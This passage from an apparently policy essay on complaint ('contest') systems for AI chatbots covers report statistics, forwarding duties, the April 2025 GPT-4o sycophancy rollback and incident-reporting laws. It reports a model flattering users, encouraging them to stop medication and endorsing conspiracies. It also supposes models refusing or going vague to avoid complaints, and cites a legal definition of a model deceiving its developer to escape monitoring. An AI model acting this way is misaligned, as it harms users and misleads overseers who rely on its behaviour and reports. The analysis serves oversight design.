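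Contests also can't show how common a problem is. If the number of contests rises from 500 to 1,000 a month while use of the chatbot triples, contests per use have fallen by a third. Companies should therefore publish the number of uses alongside the number of contests for each product and language.

Even the number of contests per use only measures complaints, and people complain most about what matters to them. Dai and colleagues studied complaints about GPT-5 on a Reddit forum in the week after OpenAI launched the model in August 2025, and found that at least 30.5% involved therapy or emotional attachment. According to OpenAI's own figures, companionship and social-emotional issues account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Both numbers can be right, because an uncommon use can still draw many complaints. The forum's users are also not typical, since Reddit users tend to be younger, more educated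 and more often male than the general population.

Audits and contests together can reveal what share of errors users report. If a random audit suggests that a chatbot wrongly refused 10,000 medical questions in a month, and users contested 50 of those refusals, they reported about 0.5% of them. By working this out for each language, the company could learn whether Polish users really are twice as likely to report errors.

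Coordinated false reports could create a false pattern or hide a real one. Twelve invented contests would be enough to create the whole Polish pattern. Without them, ten of 88 contests would be in Polish, and the likelihood ratio would be about 0.1. Someone who wanted to protect the company could instead file 50 invented contests in other languages, which would cut the ratio from 429 to about 1.2.

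The administrator should count each person once, match every contest to a logged conversation, and investigate sudden bursts. Checking a small random sample in depth works well when many contests are fake. If 12 of the 22 Polish contests were fake, a sample of five would miss all of them only about 1% of the time. Matching contests to logs won't catch a user who provokes a refusal in order to contest it, so the reviewer should also rerun the question in neutral wording. Identical text is weaker evidence of fraud than it seems, because a consumer association may have given its members a template for genuine complaints.

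These checks take time, and some reports are too serious to leave until a threshold is reached. Consumer Reports supports a public "bad if true" list, proposed by the researchers Nathan Matias and Amy Orben, that would rank possible harms before anyone has confirmed them. Harms would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. One credible report that a chatbot recommends a fatal dose would go near the top, while 500 complaints about its tone could be left for the statistics.

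## Making developers act on the patterns

A pattern in contests has no effect until it reaches someone who can change the model. Several companies often stand between the person who complains and the developer.

### How contests get lost on the way

Suppose 200 letting agencies rank applicants with the same screening software, and the company that sells it sends each application to a developer's model through an API. The model marks down people who have moved often, and every month five applicants at each agency contest the resulting rankings. To each agency, the five complaints look unrelated. The developer could see that all 1,000 have the same cause, but only if the agencies and the software company pass them on. If the agencies forward 30% of the complaints and the software company forwards 30% of those, the developer receives 90. If half of these don't identify the model version, the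 developer can properly investigate 45.

The agency has little reason to forward a contest, because it can reread the application, offer the applicant a viewing and close the file. Its contract may not mention contests, or may forbid it from sharing details of how the software behaves. The application contains personal data, so a cautious agency may pass on only "applicant unhappy with ranking". The software company may want to keep its instructions to the model secret from the developer, and may worry that forwarding a contest admits fault. Its logs may record only the name of its own product, not the version of the model behind it. Even if a contest reaches the developer, support staff can blame the software company's instructions and close the case.

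*From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as the "many hands problem". Several companies contribute to an output in different ways, so it is unclear whom a person is contesting and who has to respond. The paper proposes a research workshop and leaves the question open. For a rejected applicant, the agency that used the ranking should have to answer her, and the companies that supplied it should have to help find the cause.

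*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from safety engineering that explains why the lost contests matter. In this model, regulators and managers send instructions down a hierarchy, and accidents happen when the feedback they get is missing, wrong or late. Denial protects a company's reputation but delays this feedback, so it can prolong the harm. The paper classifies the reported responses in 6,893 entries from three incident collections and adds a category for avoidance and denial. However, its data come from media articles, which rarely cover complaints that an agency never forwarded.

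The EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to pass contests on to developers. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, inform the provider where relevant, and tell it immediately about serious incidents. But for the systems listed in Annex III this duty starts only in December 2027, and a tenant ranking may not be on that list. The provider is also the company that supplies the high-risk system, which in this example would probably be the software company, so the duty would not extend to informing the model's developer.

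A rule requiring deployers to forward contests to developers could close the gap. Each forwarded contest would include a reference number, the disputed output with names removed, the date, the language, the exact model version and the reviewer's decision. The number would stop the developer from counting a contest twice if it arrived by two routes. Developers could attach the model version to every API response, so deployers would only have to store it. Deployers would forward upheld contests within ten working days and the rest in monthly batches. The law should override contracts that forbid forwarding, and should state that forwarding a contest is not an admission of liability. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission already takes a similar position that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission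 of wrongdoing.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A developer can misread what users tell it even when no other company stands between them. OpenAI described one such case in detail after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

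The update looked good in automated tests, and the small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to check for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. OpenAI had no launch test for it either, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good results everywhere else. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

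The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Dai and colleagues recount that users posted examples online of ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI said that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

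OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a more specific second account, it said that each change had looked useful by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier chats also increased sycophancy.

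A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

Once $w$ exceeds one third, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still favours honesty. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's two accounts don't give the real weights.

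Complaints therefore helped to expose a fault that had got past automated tests, a user trial and expert review. It is uncertain how much they helped, because OpenAI mentions user feedback only as one of the signals it was watching. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The fault affected all kinds of users, it produced funny and alarming screenshots, and the company had an older version ready. Dai and colleagues contrast this case with accounts on Reddit of people whose "spiritual delusions" ChatGPT had apparently fed for weeks. Those stories reached national magazines but did not lead to similarly quick action, perhaps because a rollback could not have solved the problem.

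### Whether to train on contests

The April update is a strong argument against using contests as another reward signal, which would train a model to produce answers that draw fewer of them. People contest what they notice and dislike, so the training would favour answers that please them or conceal mistakes. If the model were penalised whenever someone contested a statement about a named person, it could avoid the penalty by refusing to discuss private people at all. Vague answers would also draw fewer contests, since they contain no claim that anyone can check. 500 organised supporters of a politician could change what the model writes about him by contesting every unflattering answer.

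Such training would also make the number of contests an unreliable measure of the model's faults. If the number fell, the company couldn't tell whether the model had fewer faults or its faults had become harder to notice.

There is still a reasonable case for training on contests. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An upheld contest is better evidence because a reviewer has checked it. Contests also reveal failures that no engineer thought to test for. If 1,000 upheld contests concerned advice about stopping medicines, a company that refused to train on them would leave patients exposed to a fault it knew how to reduce.

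But this argument supports training on corrected answers, which doesn't require rewarding a model for avoiding complaints. Engineers can investigate the cause, write new questions of the same kind without anyone's personal details, and train on answers that medical experts have approved. They should keep perhaps 300 of the 1,000 contests out of this work and use them to test the result. The reward should not depend on the number of contests or on people's satisfaction with the outcome. People should be able to get a review without letting the company train on their chat.

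This separation is hard to maintain. In April 2025, users' approval influenced the model both as a reward signal and through the user trial that OpenAI relied on to approve the launch. A company that always releases the version that draws the fewest contests is also selecting for uncomplaining users, though more slowly. A high number of contests should be able to stop a release, but a low number should never be enough to approve one.

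### Who should run the system

The developer, a deployer or an independent body could collect the contests and look for patterns. They differ in what they can see, what they want and whether people will believe them.

| | Developer | Deployer | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Logs, versions and the model itself | Its own cases and what happened afterwards | Whatever people and companies send |
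| Means of action | Change or withdraw the model | Change how staff use it, press the supplier or switch | Publicity, lawsuits, or orders if the law allows |
| Temptation | Define problems narrowly or keep results private | Blame the model for its own decisions | Choose cases that attract funding |
| Trust | Weak, since it judges its own product | Weak among people it has refused | Stronger, if its funding is independent |

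The American hospital system that studied its doctors' comments on note-taking software is one such deployer. It could report the errors to the supplier and advise doctors on how to use the software, but it could not tell from its own doctors' comments whether other hospitals had the same problems.

Independent projects can find patterns across many users, but they depend on the company to act on what they find. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but, Dai and colleagues note, never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Many outside audits also rely on grants and end when the funding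 runs out.

It would be best to divide the work between the developer and an independent body. The developer should investigate, because nobody else can examine the model as closely. The independent body should receive every forwarded contest at the same time as the developer, so that the developer can't quietly leave some out. It should also be able to demand logs and reruns. A levy on developers, based on how much people use their models, should fund it. Sending contests to both creates a second store of sensitive records, which is one more reason to remove names before forwarding them.

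### What changed conduct in other fields

People are more willing to report mistakes when the organisation that reads the reports cannot punish them. In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can describe their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it on behalf of the aviation regulator and removes identifying details, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. With similar protection, a letting agent might admit to following a ranking without reading the applications. But such protection should cover the person who reports, not shield a developer from Dana's claim.

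In medicine, reports have led directly to action. In 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants. By July 1999, the vaccine side-effect database VAERS had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine's use that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October, after further studies supported the link. Fifteen reports were enough to justify a pause because the harm was grave and it was officials' job to look for this kind of excess in reports.

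Nobody has that job in the American consumer-finance complaint system, which has no known enforcement results. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a design centred on individual complaints. FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, did better without any official power. Drivers used its statistics to organise, and the results influenced legislation.

These are selected cases, so they can't show how often complaint systems work, but they suggest that someone has to be responsible for watching complaint totals.

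### Triggers, deadlines and published counts

A contest system therefore needs rules that say in advance when a pattern requires action. The following figures are a starting point that a regulator could adjust:

| Trigger | First step | Published finding |
|---|---|---|
| One credible report that an answer could kill or seriously injure someone | A person checks it within 24 hours and blocks the answer if necessary | Within 15 days |
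| Ten upheld contests from different people with the same apparent cause | Investigation opens within 7 days | Within 60 days |
| A group's share of contests passes the statistical threshold | Investigation opens within 7 days | Within 60 days |
| Contests per use double after an update | Within 48 hours, the developer decides whether to restore the old version | Within 15 days |

The last trigger needs a minimum volume. If a product normally receives four contests a day, it will receive eight or more on about 5% of days by chance. If it normally receives 50, a day with 100 almost certainly means something has changed. The 48-hour limit is demanding but realistic, since OpenAI began its rollback a day after concluding that the April update had failed.

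When contests reach a trigger, the developer should have to respond, but not to make a particular change, because the contests may turn out to be mistaken. The developer should publish whether it found a fault, what it changed, and its reasons if it changed nothing. It should also send this response to the people whose contests led to the investigation. If it misses the deadline, the independent body should be able to publish the evidence and ask a regulator to order an investigation.

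Developers should also publish the number of uses, contests, contests upheld and investigations opened each quarter, along with the median time to an answer, for each product, model version and language. They should combine very small groups so that nobody can identify a person from the figures.

Companies will object, with some reason, that such counts punish those that make complaining easy. Suppose one company puts a contest button beside every answer and upholds 200 contests per million uses, while a rival hides its form and upholds 25. The rival looks eight times better but may have the worse model. Random audits allow a fairer comparison. The published counts are more useful for tracking one company over time, as long as it reports any changes to its contest form.

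After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception or a bad "personality" as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible but voluntary, and they don't set a deadline for answering a pattern of complaints or commit OpenAI to publishing the number of complaints.

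### What incident laws require

Existing laws set deadlines, but for events much more serious than most contests. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category.

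In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the RAISE Act's reporting rules.

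| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
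| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European duties could apply to some ordinary contests. The act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Proving a malfunction may not be difficult, because the term includes misclassifications and unexpected behaviour under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

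So if contests revealed that a hiring system discriminated against women, its provider might have to report the discrimination. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. Article 73 formally began to apply in August 2026, but companies can argue, as with Article 86, that no hiring system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

The duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models might cover the case of the man who stopped taking his medication, if the model's answers contributed to serious harm to his health. Dana could argue that a false accusation breaches the GDPR's accuracy rule, which protects a fundamental right, but regulators probably don't want a serious-incident report for each false sentence. The nurse's refused question and the stereotyped crime stories would probably never qualify as serious incidents.

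The American laws are much narrower. Both define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- Someone tampers with or steals a model's parameters, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

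A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. If a chatbot misled ten thousand people separately, that would not count as one such incident. The April update almost certainly would not have counted either.

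Both laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents to a state office. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and public-records laws don't apply to the reports. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 and New York from 2028. Developers must also publish a way to contact them when they release a frontier model, but neither law requires them to reply. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and individuals cannot sue under its act.

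A high threshold makes sense for offices that respond to disasters, since thousands of contests about wrong dates would make the most important reports hard to find. Legislators could keep that threshold and add a lower tier for contests. Developers would send the office their quarterly counts, and would have to report an individual pattern only when it reached one of the published triggers.
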